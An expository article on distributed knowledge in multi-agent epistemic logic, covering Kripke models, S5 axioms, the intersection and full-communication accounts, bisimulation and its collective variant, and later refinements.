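# Distributed knowledge in multi-agent epistemic logic and its recovery through tree-shaped state spaces

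## Possible worlds, individual knowledge and the knowledge of a coalition

Epistemic logic studies what follows from the fact that someone knows something, and what people know about one another's knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact when its members could deduce it by pooling what they know, even if no member knows it alone. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), a standard textbook of the field, gives this example. Alice knows that Bob loves one of two women, Carol or Susan, while Charlie knows only that he does not love Carol. Neither knows whom Bob loves, but together they could conclude that it is Susan. A "wise man" who knew everything that Alice and Charlie know would know this.

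Common knowledge is at the other end of the scale. A group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The computer scientist John McCarthy described common knowledge as what "any fool" knows.

### Origins in distributed computing

The idea that knowledge can be spread across a group predates its formalization in logic. In *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge*, Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois (2026) trace it to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued against central planning in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, and to the philosopher Risto Hilpinen, who wrote of "impersonal knowledge" in 1977.

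The logical notion of distributed knowledge came from computer science. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses presented it at a 1984 conference on distributed computing, and the full version appeared as *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses 1990). Engineers designing communication protocols say that once the sender receives the acknowledgement, it "knows" that the packet has arrived and can safely discard it. Halpern and Moses wanted to make such talk exact, and found that they also had to describe what groups of processors know. In their example, the states of all the processors taken together may imply that the system has deadlocked, even though no single processor has that information. An algorithm that detects the deadlock turns this distributed knowledge into the knowledge of some processor.

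Halpern and Moses first called distributed knowledge "implicit knowledge", a term that also appears in the title of Fagin and Vardi's *Knowledge and Implicit Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1986). They changed the name because others were using the same phrase for something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, two books published in 1995, *Reasoning About Knowledge* and a volume by John-Jules Meyer and Wiebe van der Hoek, showed how fertile the exchange between computer science and epistemic logic had become.

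### Worlds and what one agent knows

The formal treatment goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who described knowledge in terms of uncertainty. There are other ways things could have been, called possible worlds, and an agent's information rules out some of them. The agent knows a fact if it is true in every world the agent cannot rule out.

In one example, two players each draw a card from a pack of three, A, B and C, and the third card stays face down. There are six possible worlds, one for each deal. In the world (A, B), player 1 holds A and player 2 holds B. Player 1 cannot tell this deal from (A, C), and so knows that player 2 holds B or C, but not which. *A Model for Knowledge*, the textbook's second chapter, also uses the game to explain why a model must contain worlds that an agent has ruled out. In (A, B), player 1 knows the deal is not (B, C). But player 1 considers (A,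 C) possible, and in (A, C) player 2 would consider (B, C) possible. A model without (B, C) would therefore misdescribe what player 1 knows about player 2's knowledge.

A model, then, has three components: a set of worlds, a valuation that fixes which basic propositions are true at each world, and for each agent a an individual relation, written ~a. The notation w ~a v means that a cannot tell w and v apart. Logicians write K_a φ for "agent a knows φ" and evaluate it with one clause:

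K_a φ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world v with w ~a v.

Since K_a φ is itself a formula, the clause also applies to K_b K_a φ, "b knows that a knows φ", and to more deeply nested formulas.

The usual assumption is that ~a is an equivalence relation. It is reflexive (w ~a w), symmetric (if w ~a v then v ~a w) and transitive (if w ~a v and v ~a u then w ~a u). This is the right choice whenever an agent's uncertainty depends only on the information the agent has, because "having the same information in both worlds" is a relation of just this kind. Knowledge then has what logicians call the S5 properties, after the traditional name of an axiom system:

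- Distribution: if a knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, then a knows ψ.
- Truth: K_a φ → φ. Only true things can be known.
- Positive introspection: K_a φ → K_a K_a φ. An agent who knows something knows that he or she knows it.
- Negative introspection: ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ. An agent who does not know something knows that, too.
- Necessitation, a rule: if φ is valid, meaning true at every world of every model, then so is K_a φ.

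Truth follows from reflexivity, since an agent can never rule out the actual world. Positive introspection follows from transitivity. For negative introspection, suppose that agent a does not know φ at w. Then φ is false at some world u with w ~a u. Let v be any world that a cannot tell from w. By symmetry and transitivity, v ~a u, so a does not know φ at v either. Since this holds for every such v, a knows at w that a does not know φ.

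Distribution and necessitation hold whatever the relation is, and they make the agents perfect reasoners. K_a φ is therefore best read as "φ follows from a's information". Halpern and Moses state that a processor can know something in this sense without being aware of it or computing anything. Philosophers have objected to several of the S5 properties, most of all to negative introspection. Fagin and colleagues answer that no single notion of knowledge is the true one and that the choice should depend on the application. For pooling, the idealisation does little harm, at least when the question is only what follows from the group's information and not how long its members would need to work it out.

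### Three relations for a group

There are several reasonable ways to define what it means for a coalition G, any non-empty set of agents, to know something. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives each definition its own relation between worlds and uses the same truth clause for all of them.

- Everyone in G knows φ, written E_G φ. The relation is the union of the members' relations: φ must hold at every world that at least one member cannot rule out.
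- φ is common knowledge in G, written C_G φ. The relation is the transitive closure of that union. It connects w to v if a finite chain of steps leads from w to v, each step along the relation of some member.
- φ is distributed knowledge in G, written D_G φ. The relation, written ~G, is the intersection of the members' relations: w ~G v when w ~a v for every a in G.

A larger relation means more uncertainty and so less knowledge. Taking the union of two people's uncertainty therefore yields only the facts that both of them know, while taking the intersection yields more than either of them knows. Distributed knowledge uses the intersection because one member's evidence is enough for the group. If a can exclude a world, the group can exclude it, whatever b thinks, so the only worlds left are those that nobody in the group can exclude. Halpern and Moses make the same point in terms of views.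 A processor's view is the information on which its knowledge depends, and a group's joint view lists the views of all its members. The group's distributed knowledge is exactly what a single agent with the joint view would know.

This intersection account is standard, though some logicians would rather base distributed knowledge on what the members could tell each other.

### A worked example

Let p stand for "the order has shipped" and q for "the customer has been billed". Agent a reads a report that lists only orders shipped without a bill. Agent b works at the loading dock and sees whether the order leaves. There are four worlds, one for each combination of truth values, and "10" is the world where p is true and q is false. Agent a can tell 10 from the other three worlds but cannot tell those three apart. Agent b can tell the worlds where p is true from those where it is false.

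| Actual world | a cannot rule out | b cannot rule out | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11, 01, 00 | 11, 10 | 11 | all four |
| 10 | 10 | 11, 10 | 10 | 11, 10 |
| 01 | 11, 01, 00 | 01, 00 | 01, 00 | 11, 01, 00 |
| 00 | 11, 01, 00 | 01, 00 | 01, 00 | 11, 01, 00 |

Suppose the actual world is 11. The report in front of a is empty. "If p then q" is true at all three worlds that a cannot rule out, so a knows p → q. But q is true at 11 and false at 00, so a does not know q. Agent b cannot rule out 11 or 10. Since p is true at both, b knows p, but q is false at 10, so b does not know q either. The only world that neither agent can rule out is 11, and q is true there, so q is distributed knowledge between a and b.

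In this world, agent b cannot rule out 10, and at 10 the report would have listed the order. So b does not know that a knows p → q. But b does know that a knows whether p → q is true, since a has the answer in both worlds that b considers possible. Distributed knowledge does not require even this, because the members need not know who holds the missing information.

Halpern and Moses arrange the grades of group knowledge in a hierarchy. Common knowledge of φ implies that everyone knows φ, which implies that someone knows it, which implies that it is distributed knowledge, which implies that it is true. The same four worlds show that none of these implications can be reversed. At 10, both agents know p, but b cannot exclude 11, where a would not know p. So b does not know that a knows p, and p is not common knowledge. At 11, b knows p but a does not. Also at 11, q is distributed knowledge,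 but neither agent knows it. At 01, the customer has been billed, so q is true, but the intersection still contains 00, so the group cannot establish q even by pooling everything it knows.

Pooling knowledge can also rule out some possibilities while leaving more than one open. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, the daughters of Alice and Betty are each at either the playground or the library, and each girl has promised to call her own mother if she is at the playground without the other. Neither mother gets a call. Alice can infer that if her daughter is at the playground, then Betty's is too, and Betty can infer the reverse. Together they know that the girls are in the same place, but not which place.

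Distributed knowledge is not simply the union of everything the members know, though popular accounts often describe it that way. The order at 11 shows the difference, because neither a nor b knows q, so the union of what they know does not include it. The union corresponds to "someone in the group knows", which is a strictly stronger condition than distributed knowledge. Liang and Wáng (2024), in *Field Knowledge as a Dual to Distributed Knowledge*, also caution that distributed knowledge is "not merely the union of what each knows". One has to add at least whatever follows logically from the members' combined knowledge. Whether that is enough to reach the intersection is part of the dispute over the definition.

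### The same picture in economics

Game theorists and economists usually work without formulas. They follow Robert Aumann, who modelled information by partitions in 1976. A partition divides the set of worlds into cells that do not overlap. The agent can tell which cell contains the actual world but cannot distinguish between worlds in the same cell. Partitions correspond one to one with equivalence relations, so the two models differ only in notation. In the example, a's cells are {11, 01, 00} and {10}, and b's are {11, 10} and {01, 00}.

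An event is any set of worlds. Agent a knows an event e at w when P_a(w) ⊆ e, where P_a(w) is the cell of a's partition that contains w. Distributed knowledge corresponds to the join of the members' partitions, which is the coarsest partition at least as fine as each of them. Here the join has the cells {11}, {10} and {01, 00}. Common knowledge corresponds to the meet, which is the finest partition at least as coarse as each of them. Here the meet has a single cell containing all four worlds, so a and b have common knowledge only of what is true in every world.

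One important difference is that any set of worlds counts as an event, even if no formula defines it. An economist can therefore state that a group knows an event that the logical language cannot describe.

### Axioms for distributed knowledge

The intersection of equivalence relations is again an equivalence relation. It follows that D_G has all the S5 properties, for every coalition G, by the same proofs as for K_a. (E_G does not, because a union of transitive relations can fail to be transitive. In the example the union connects 10 to 11 and 11 to 01 but not 10 to 01, which is why everyone can know p at 10 without everyone knowing that everyone does.) Two further axioms connect the coalitions to one another:

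- D_{a} φ ↔ K_a φ. The distributed knowledge of a one-member group is that member's knowledge.
- D_G φ → D_H φ whenever G ⊆ H. Larger groups know at least as much.

The second axiom holds because a new member can only remove worlds from the intersection. These axioms let us derive the conclusion about the order without looking at any worlds. From K_a(p → q), the first axiom gives D_{a}(p → q), and the second then gives D_{a,b}(p → q). In the same way, K_b p gives D_{a,b} p. Distribution for the group {a, b} then gives D_{a,b} q.

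Balbiani and colleagues use a slightly shorter list, because they treat K_a as an abbreviation for D_{a} and omit positive introspection, which the other S5 principles imply. By their account, Rohit Parikh and R. Ramanujam proposed the axioms in 1985 as part of a logic of knowledge and time, without claiming that the list was complete. In 1992 Fagin, Halpern and Vardi proved that it was, as did van der Hoek and Meyer by a different method.

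### Completeness and the canonical model

An axiom system is sound for a class of models if every formula it proves is valid, meaning true at every world of every model in the class. It is complete if it proves every valid formula. We can usually prove soundness by checking the axioms one by one. Completeness is harder to prove because it requires a proof for each of the infinitely many valid formulas.

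A formula is consistent if the axioms do not prove its negation. To prove completeness, logicians show that every consistent formula is true at some world in some model. This is enough because if a valid formula φ had no proof, ¬φ would be consistent and therefore true at some world, so φ would not be valid.

We construct the worlds of such a model from formulas. A set of formulas is consistent if no finite part of it leads to a contradiction. A consistent set is maximal if adding any other formula would make it inconsistent. Every consistent formula belongs to at least one maximal consistent set. To construct one, we list all the formulas of the language, start with the given formula, and go down the list, adding each formula that keeps the set consistent. The resulting set contains exactly one of φ and ¬φ for every formula φ, along with everything that follows from its members, so it describes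 a possible world as fully as the language allows.

Fagin and colleagues show how to build the canonical model, a model for individual knowledge, from these descriptions. Its worlds are all the maximal consistent sets, and a basic proposition is true at a set V if it belongs to V. V stands in a's relation to W if W contains every φ for which K_a φ is in V, that is, everything that a knows according to V.

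The construction works because of the truth lemma: a formula is true at V in this model exactly when it belongs to V. The proof is by induction on the structure of formulas, and only the step for K_a ψ is difficult. If K_a ψ belongs to V, then by the definition of the relation ψ belongs to every W that a cannot rule out, so K_a ψ is true at V. Now suppose K_a ψ does not belong to V. We need a world W that a cannot rule out and at which ψ is false. Let S consist of ¬ψ and all the φ with K_a φ in V. If S were inconsistent, finitely many of those φ would together imply ψ. By necessitation and distribution, the corresponding formulas K_a φ would imply K_a ψ, so K_a ψ would belong to V, contrary to assumption. S is therefore consistent and extends to a maximal consistent set W, which a cannot rule out and at which ψ is false.

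The S5 axioms make each agent's relation an equivalence relation. Because V contains every instance of K_a φ → φ, it contains φ whenever it contains K_a φ, so the relation is reflexive. The introspection axioms give the other properties in much the same way. This completes the proof for individual knowledge. When the language includes distributed knowledge, the proof has a gap, because the construction does not guarantee that the relation built from D_G-formulas equals the intersection of the members' relations. Balbiani and colleagues write that the canonical model "is not of the right kind".

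### When two models agree

The canonical model has one world for each full description. Other models may have several worlds that fit the same description, and logicians compare such models using bisimulations. A bisimulation between two models M and M′ links worlds of M to worlds of M′ under three conditions. First, linked worlds agree on the basic propositions. Second, if w is linked to w′ and an agent a cannot tell w from v, then v is linked to some world v′ in M′ that a cannot tell from w′. The third condition is the second with the two models exchanged. Worlds linked in this way are bisimilar.

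For example, let M have two worlds that a cannot tell apart, one where p is true and one where p is false. Let M′ have the same two worlds and a duplicate of the p-world, with a unable to tell any of the three apart. If we link the p-world of M to both p-worlds of M′, and link the two worlds where p is false to each other, all three conditions hold. The duplicate does not change what a knows, including what a knows about a's own knowledge.

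Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that bisimilar worlds satisfy the same formulas about individual and common knowledge. The result does not extend to distributed knowledge. They give two bisimilar worlds, in different models, such that p is distributed knowledge between a and b at one but not at the other. This can happen because bisimulation matches the steps of one agent at a time, so a step that a and b can both take in the first model may have two separate counterparts in the second, one for each agent. D_{a,b} depends on whether there is a single world that neither agent can exclude, and the matching may not preserve such a world. A stricter relation, group bisimulation, requires each step to have a counterpart open to exactly the same set of agents, and it preserves the truth values of formulas with D_G.

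## Pooled information or communicable knowledge: two accounts of distributed knowledge

Each agent can know exactly the same things in two worlds while what the agents know together differs between them. Some logicians see this as a flaw in the intersection account, and others see it as a fact about groups. They disagree because "pooling what the agents know" can mean two things.

On the intersection account, a group can rule out any world that at least one member can rule out. The argument for it rests on what the members' information excludes, not on what they can say, so it does not matter how they share that information. Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, mention that they could talk in a language richer than epistemic logic, point at the worlds they consider impossible, or merge their databases. The intersection account is often the right one in distributed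 computing, where, for example, detecting a deadlock does not depend on whether any processor could express its state as a formula.

On the full-communication account, D_G φ holds when φ follows from the formulas that members of G know individually. These are the D-free formulas ψ such that K_a ψ is true for some member a of G. φ follows from them if, in every model, it is true at every world where they are all true.

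The reason for this account is that a group seems unable to use knowledge that its members could never state to one another. Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, in *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed (Neither Is It Always Implicit)*, imagine three computer scientists working on a proof that P ≠ NP. One has proved a first lemma, another a second, and the third that the two lemmas imply the theorem. They would have their proof if they met at a conference, but if they had no way of combining what they know, it would be odd to call the theorem distributed knowledge among them. Van der Hoek and colleagues doubt that group knowledge is "of any use" when the members cannot turn it into knowledge of their own.

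Anything that is distributed knowledge on the full-communication account is also distributed knowledge on the intersection account. If no member can rule out a world, then every formula that any member knows is true there, and so is any φ that those formulas entail. A four-world model shows that the converse fails.

### Four worlds and two worlds

Suppose a and b each toss a coin and look only at their own. Let p stand for "the coins match". Then p is true in two worlds, w1 (both heads) and w2 (both tails), and false in two others, v1 (a has heads, b has tails) and v2 (a has tails, b has heads). Agent a cannot distinguish w1 from v1, or w2 from v2. Agent b cannot distinguish v1 from w2, or v2 from w1. If we draw the worlds as corners and connect each indistinguishable pair, we get a square whose sides belong alternately to a and b.

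| Actual world | p | a cannot rule out | b cannot rule out | Neither can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | w1, v1 | w1, v2 | w1 |
| w2 | true | w2, v2 | w2, v1 | w2 |
| v1 | false | v1, w1 | v1, w2 | v1 |
| v2 | false | v2, w2 | v2, w1 | v2 |

At w1, the only world that neither agent can rule out is w1 itself. Since p is true there, D_{a,b} p holds at w1 on the intersection account. The last column contains a single world in every row, so together a and b know everything that is true.

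Now take a model with only two worlds, u and t, where p is true at u and false at t. Neither agent can tell them apart. At u the intersection contains both worlds, so D_{a,b} p fails.

The coins are only an aid to the imagination. In the formal language, p is the only basic proposition, and no formula means "a's coin shows heads". Roelofsen (2005), in *Exploring Logical Perspectives on Distributed Information and its Dynamics*, uses this pair of models to show that bisimilar worlds can differ on distributed knowledge. To see that they are bisimilar, link w1 and w2 to u, and link v1 and v2 to t. Then check the three conditions:

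1. Linked worlds agree on p, since p is true at w1, w2 and u and false at v1, v2 and t.
2. Every step in the square has a counterpart in the two-world model. From w1, agent a can go to w1 or v1, and from u the same agent can go to u or t, which are the worlds linked to them. Agent b can go from w1 to w1 or v2, and again u and t are the counterparts. The other three corners work in the same way, because each agent always has one p-world and one not-p world to choose from.
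3. Every step in the two-world model has a counterpart in the square. From u, either agent can go to u or t. From w1, agent a has w1 and v1 to match them, and agent b has w1 and v2. The same holds for the other links.

Therefore, w1 and u satisfy the same formulas about individual knowledge, however deeply nested, and the same formulas about common knowledge. But D_{a,b} p is true at w1 and false at u, so individual knowledge does not determine group knowledge in the intersection sense.

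The two accounts differ at w1. Because w1 and u are bisimilar, a knows exactly the same formulas at both, and so does b. At u the two agents have the same relation, so each knows exactly the formulas true at both u and t. Combining their knowledge therefore adds nothing to what either knows alone. All of these formulas are true at t, where p is false, so they do not entail p. On the full-communication account, p is therefore not distributed knowledge at w1.

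The two agents could find out whether their coins match by showing each other the coins, so it may seem absurd to deny that they could. But doing so would reveal which side each coin shows, which the formal language cannot express. If we add a proposition h for "a's coin shows heads", the two accounts no longer disagree. At w1, a knows h, and b, whose own coin shows heads, knows that h is true exactly when p is. Together, these two pieces of knowledge imply p, so both accounts now count p as distributed knowledge.

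So the dispute is largely about whether the agents are limited to the language in which the logician describes them, which Roelofsen's draft *Bisimulation and Distributed Knowledge Revisited* (2005) treats as the deciding factor. If the agents can communicate only in that language, the full-communication account is right and the intersection account attributes too much knowledge to them. If they can convey every distinction they can make, the intersection account is right and the full-communication account attributes too little. This seems better than choosing one account for all cases, though it means that the model alone doesn't determine which definition to use.

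### Why the members may not talk about distributed knowledge

The full-communication account leaves out formulas that contain D. Galimullin and Kuijer show that if a and b could use the whole language, the definition would become circular in a damaging way.

Their model has three p-worlds and three worlds where p is false, and no formula without D distinguishes worlds of the same kind. Suppose D_{a,b} p is true at one p-world, s, and nowhere else. Then the formula D_{a,b} p picks out s, and other formulas pick out the remaining five worlds by how they are connected to s, so a and b can each state exactly which worlds they consider possible. At s, these statements together leave only s, so D_{a,b} p is true there, as assumed. Now suppose D_{a,b} p is true nowhere. Then the agents have no informative formulas to offer each other, so D_{a,b} p is true nowhere, as assumed. Both assumptions satisfy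 the definition, so it does not settle whether p is distributed knowledge at s.

### What "follows from" means

Van der Hoek and colleagues arrived at the notion of full communication by asking in what sense a group's knowledge follows from its members' knowledge. They distinguish two ways of deriving a conclusion from premises, which differ in how they use necessitation, the rule for inferring K_a φ from φ.

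In a strong derivation, one may apply necessitation to the premises, which treats them as facts that everyone knows from the start. In a local derivation, one may apply it only to theorems of the logic, so the premises describe a single situation, which the agents may know little about.

With strong derivations, any premises that prove a group knows φ also prove that each member knows φ. Suppose the premises yield D_G φ. Distributed knowledge is always true, so the premises also yield φ, and necessitation then gives K_a φ for every agent a. This is the reason for the claim in the paper's subtitle that group knowledge is not always "implicit". The result also holds for local derivations without premises, but can fail when there are premises. For example, from K_a(p → q) and K_b p one can locally derive D_{a,b} q, but neither K_a q nor K_b q.

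A first attempt at defining when group knowledge is distributed over the members requires that, whenever D_G φ is derivable, there are formulas, one for each member, such that one can derive that each member knows their formula and that the formulas together imply φ. Each of these three derivations may or may not use the premises, and may be strong or local, which gives 64 versions of the definition. In 49 of them group knowledge is distributed, but for trivial reasons. For example, if the premises already yield φ, the members need contribute only tautologies. In 13 others it is not distributed.

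The last two versions amount to the same one. It uses local derivations throughout, and allows the premises when establishing what the members and the group know but not when establishing that the members' formulas imply φ. This version also fails, although it looks like the right notion. If the only premise is "a knows p or b knows p", it follows that the group knows p. But the premise leaves open which of them knows p, so no formula that a is sure to know, combined with one that b is sure to know, implies p.

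The remedy is to look for the formulas separately in each situation. If a knows p, a contributes it, and otherwise b does. Van der Hoek and colleagues call the resulting condition the principle of full communication: wherever D_G φ is true, the formulas that the members know there entail φ. They give a six-world model in which intersection knowledge violates even this principle. In a footnote, they credit Mark Ryan with noticing that two of the worlds are unnecessary. They kept the larger model because everything true in the smaller one is group knowledge, as in the four-world square, and they did not want to suggest that the counterexample depends on this.

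### When the accounts agree

Van der Hoek and colleagues also identify models in which the principle holds. A model is distinguishing if, for any two of its worlds, some formula is true at one and false at the other. In a finite distinguishing model, the two accounts of distributed knowledge coincide.

This holds because each world w in such a model has a formula that is true only there. For every other world, some formula is true at w and false at that world, and joining these formulas with "and" gives the formula for w. Joining the formulas for several worlds with "or" gives a formula true at exactly those worlds, so each member can state precisely which worlds he or she has not ruled out. If φ is true throughout the intersection of the members' sets, then "if all these statements are true, φ is true" holds at every world of the model, so every member knows it. That conditional and the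 members' statements entail φ.

Neither condition is enough alone. The square is finite, but no formula about individual knowledge separates w1 from w2. Infinite distinguishing models can fail too, since a member may need infinitely many formulas to describe what he or she has ruled out.

Roelofsen attributes the mismatch to a difference between the worlds an agent has ruled out and the formulas the agent knows. At w1, everything a knows is true at v2, yet a has ruled out v2. This exclusion affects the intersection of the agents' sets of possible worlds but not the combination of their formulas. The two accounts agree in models that are both tight and saturated. A model is tight if an agent never rules out a world compatible with everything the agent knows. It is saturated if, for every set of formulas consistent with what an agent knows, the agent considers possible some world where they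 are all true. The square is saturated, like every finite model, but not tight. The canonical model for individual knowledge is both tight and saturated.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Roelofsen also gives a condition that is both sufficient and necessary, namely that for every group and every world, each formula consistent with the members' combined formulas is true somewhere in the intersection. To see that it is sufficient, suppose the condition holds and the members' formulas do not entail φ. Then ¬φ is consistent with them, so it is true somewhere in the intersection, and D_G φ fails on both accounts. To see that it is necessary, suppose some formula ψ is consistent with what the members know but true nowhere in the intersection. Then ¬ψ is distributed knowledge on the intersection account, although the members' formulas do not entail it.

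Gerbrandy (1999) had already proved in *Bisimulations on Planet Kripke* that the accounts agree under a stronger condition of this type, which concerns whole sets of formulas and allows D in those formulas. The exact condition nearly restates the agreement it characterizes, so tightness and saturation probably explain more.

Changing the definition of distributed knowledge can also make the two accounts agree. In *Contraction Semantics for Distributed Knowledge*, Roelofsen and Wang (2005) propose merging all bisimilar worlds before taking the intersection. Merging w1 with w2 and v1 with v2 turns the square into the two-world model, where D_{a,b} p fails. They prove that, for finite models, this rule always matches the full-communication account and the same distributed knowledge holds at bisimilar worlds. But merging discards the information a and b have about their coins. In the draft on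 bisimulation, Roelofsen calls the proposal "nothing but a technical trick".

### Collective bisimulation

If one keeps the intersection account, the natural step is to change when two models count as equivalent. Ordinary bisimulation compares what each agent considers possible. Roelofsen argues that when groups matter, one should also compare what each group considers possible.

A collective bisimulation links worlds in two models that agree on the basic propositions and satisfy two further conditions. If w is linked to w′ and no member of a group G can tell w from v, then v must be linked to some v′ that no member of G can tell from w′. The same must hold with the two models exchanged. This relation is slightly looser than the group bisimulation of van Ditmarsch and colleagues, because agents outside G may also be unable to tell w′ from v′. For groups with one member, the conditions reduce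 to those of ordinary bisimulation.

Linked worlds satisfy the same formulas with D_G. The proof is by induction on the structure of formulas. If w and w′ are linked and D_G ψ is false at w, then ψ is false at some v that no member of G can distinguish from w. The link guarantees a matching v′, where ψ is also false by the induction hypothesis, so D_G ψ is false at w′.

Roelofsen also describes the comparison as a game between two players, Spoiler, who tries to show that two worlds differ, and Duplicator, who tries to show that they do not. In each round, Spoiler picks a group and moves in one of the models to a world that the group cannot rule out. Duplicator must answer with a move for the same group in the other model. Duplicator wins if the two worlds reached after the last round agree on the basic propositions. Starting from w1 and u, Spoiler wins in one round by choosing the group {a,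 b} and moving from u to t. Duplicator can then only stay at w1, where p is true, but p is false at t. If Spoiler could choose only single agents, Duplicator could keep answering forever. When there are finitely many basic propositions, two worlds agree on all formulas with D_G exactly when Duplicator can win the game at every length.

With ordinary bisimulation, merging equivalent worlds always gives a model bisimilar to the original, but this fails for the new relation. In the square, w1 and w2 are collectively bisimilar, as are v1 and v2, yet merging each pair gives the two-world model, which is not collectively bisimilar to the square. Roelofsen replies in the draft that the problem disappears in models where agents can distinguish only what their language can express. Where they can distinguish more, nobody should merge the worlds. If agent a has seen heads in w1 and tails in w2, they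 are different worlds, even if no formula records the difference.

Roelofsen's *Distributed knowledge* (2007) presents both the exact condition for full communication and the extended bisimulation. Collective bisimulation has since been used in distributed computing, where *Communication Pattern Logic* (2022) proves that certain updates in which agents send one another information preserve it.

### Twelve ways of sharing

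The choice between formulas and direct pooling is only one of several that a definition of distributed knowledge has to make. Galimullin and Kuijer ask four questions about how a group might come to learn that φ is true:

- **Form.** Do the members share formulas that they know, or do they convey directly which worlds they have ruled out?
- **Amount.** If they share formulas, does each member contribute one formula or a set that may be infinite? (Any finite number of formulas can be joined into one, so a limit of, say, five would make no difference.)
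- **Order.** Do they speak simultaneously or in turn? If in turn, does the conversation have an ordinary infinite sequence of steps, one for each natural number, or may it continue after infinitely many steps have passed?
- **Who must learn.** Does every member have to learn φ, or is one enough?

Some combinations make no sense. For example, amount and order do not apply when the members pool their information directly. In all twelve combinations that remain, the members have to learn that φ was true at the start, before they shared anything. This matters for a sentence such as "p is true, but a does not know it". If b knows p and a knows that a does not know p, they can discover together that the sentence was true, although it stops being true as soon as a learns p.

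One variant is stronger than another if whatever counts as distributed knowledge on the first also counts on the second. Under this definition, the twelve variants fall into five classes. Each row of the table is strictly stronger than the row below it.

| How the members share | Equivalent variants | Example that separates it from the next row |
|---|---|---|
| One formula each | 4 | Two infinite series of coin tosses |
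| Sets of formulas, everyone must learn φ | 2 | A rule that only one member knows |
| Sets of formulas, one member must learn φ | 2 | A conversation with two infinite rounds |
| Sets of formulas, conversation of any length | 2 | The four-world square |
| Direct pooling (intersection) | 2 | |

When each agent contributes a single formula, neither the order of the contributions nor the number of agents who must learn φ makes any difference. Suppose that only agent a learns φ from an exchange. Then a already knew that if all the contributed formulas are true, so is φ. If a adds this conditional to his or her own contribution, everyone learns φ. The agents also do not need to take turns. If a says "p" and b, who knows p → q, replies "q", then b could have said "if p, then q" at the same time as a spoke. In general, each speaker can replace "ψ" with "if everything said before me is true, then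 ψ". Together, these conditionals have the same effect as the original statements.

All four variants are equivalent to the full-communication account. If the members' formulas entail φ, then finitely many of them do, by a property of epistemic logic called compactness. Each member can combine his or her share of these into a single formula. Conversely, if the members learn φ by exchanging single formulas, they know the conditional from those formulas to φ, which together with the formulas entails φ. Galimullin and Kuijer point out that the argument fails if the members may also speak about common knowledge, because the richer logic is not compact.

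**Infinite sets.** Their first counterexample is an infinite version of the square. Suppose a and b each toss a coin infinitely many times, and the language now has a proposition for the result of every toss. Each agent knows only their own results, and both know that r is true exactly when the two series match at every position. In fact every toss comes up tails. If a lists all of a's results and b lists all of b's, both can conclude that r is true. But a single formula contains only finitely many propositions. Whatever formulas a and b choose, some toss is missing from both, so neither agent can rule out that the series differ there. In this model, r is distributed knowledge if the agents may share infinite sets of formulas, but not if they may share only one formula each.

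Galimullin and Kuijer give b an extra piece of information to separate "everyone must learn φ" from "one member must learn φ". If the number of mismatches is finite, the truth of r now depends on whether that number is even or odd, and only b knows which makes r true. Both agents know that r is false if there are infinitely many mismatches. In the actual case, there are no mismatches and an even number makes r true, so b knows that r is true once a has listed all the results. Agent a never finds out, because no formula expresses the rule and because b, speaking at the same time as a, cannot wait for the full list and then say "r".

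Letting them take turns through an ordinary infinite sequence of steps does not help, because only finitely many statements come before each step, so the speaker could have spoken at once by using a conditional. But if the conversation can continue after the infinite list is complete, b can announce r at the next step, and then everyone knows it. So in conversations of unlimited length, it no longer matters how many members have to learn φ.

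The third example has three agents and shows that unlimited conversations can also achieve something new. Agent a knows an infinite table of facts. Agents b and c each know a different rule for drawing conclusions from the table's columns, and neither can express its rule as a formula. The truth of z depends on how b's conclusions compare with c's. At first, b and c have nothing informative to say. Agent a takes infinitely many steps to read out the whole table, and b and c then take infinitely many more to announce their conclusions. The three agents learn z only after that. In simultaneous sharing, or in one infinite round, b and c never have anything to contribute, so nobody learns z.

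Finally, in the four-world square, direct pooling gives a different result from every kind of sharing by formulas. At w1, a knows only formulas that are true at both w1 and v1. Because w2 is bisimilar to w1, and v2 to v1, those formulas are true at all four worlds, so stating them rules out none of them. The same is true for b, so neither agent learns anything from the other, however long they talk.

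The differences in the middle of the table depend on infinite sets of formulas, which nobody shares in practice. For conversations between real agents, the important distinction is still between stating formulas and pooling information directly. Galimullin and Kuijer do not choose between the two, but they note that logicians have axiomatized only the intersection account. They call the open task of finding axioms for the others "both colossal and irresistibly tempting".

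### Members who do not reason equally well

So far every agent has had full introspection. Crescenzi (2023) argues in *Group knowledge and individual introspection* that the intersection account gives the wrong result when some members of a group reason better than others.

In Crescenzi's example, the world has two possible states, 1 and 2. Ann can never tell which is actual. Bob knows that it is state 1 whenever it is, but in state 2 he considers both possible. A perfect reasoner in Bob's position would notice in state 2 that he does not know the state to be 1, and conclude that it must be 2. Bob lacks negative introspection, so he does not notice this. In state 2, therefore, neither Ann nor Bob can rule out state 1, so on the intersection account the group cannot either. But Ann is a perfect reasoner. If Bob shares all his knowledge with her, she will draw the conclusion he missed and can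 then tell him. Crescenzi concludes that Ann and Bob have distributed knowledge of the actual state, whichever it is.

To treat such cases in general, Crescenzi models how each member draws conclusions from what the others report. Some members have full introspection, some have only positive introspection, and some have neither. What members end up knowing can depend on the order in which they draw inferences, so two people with the same introspective ability may reach different conclusions from the same reports. If one member can reproduce every inference that anyone in the group can make, it is enough for everyone to report to that "wise man". Otherwise, some two members can always do so jointly. Everyone first reports to everyone else, and then those two talk to each other. The result is what the group would have known if a wise man had joined it.

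One can reply that the example violates the standard account's assumption that each agent's relation is an equivalence relation. Bob considers state 1 possible in state 2, but he does not consider state 2 possible in state 1, so his relation is not symmetric. Crescenzi accepts that the standard definition is correct when all members are equally introspective, and treats it as a special case. The objection therefore does not affect the intersection account for groups whose members all satisfy the S5 properties, but it is a reason not to take intersections automatically in models of agents who lack some of these properties.

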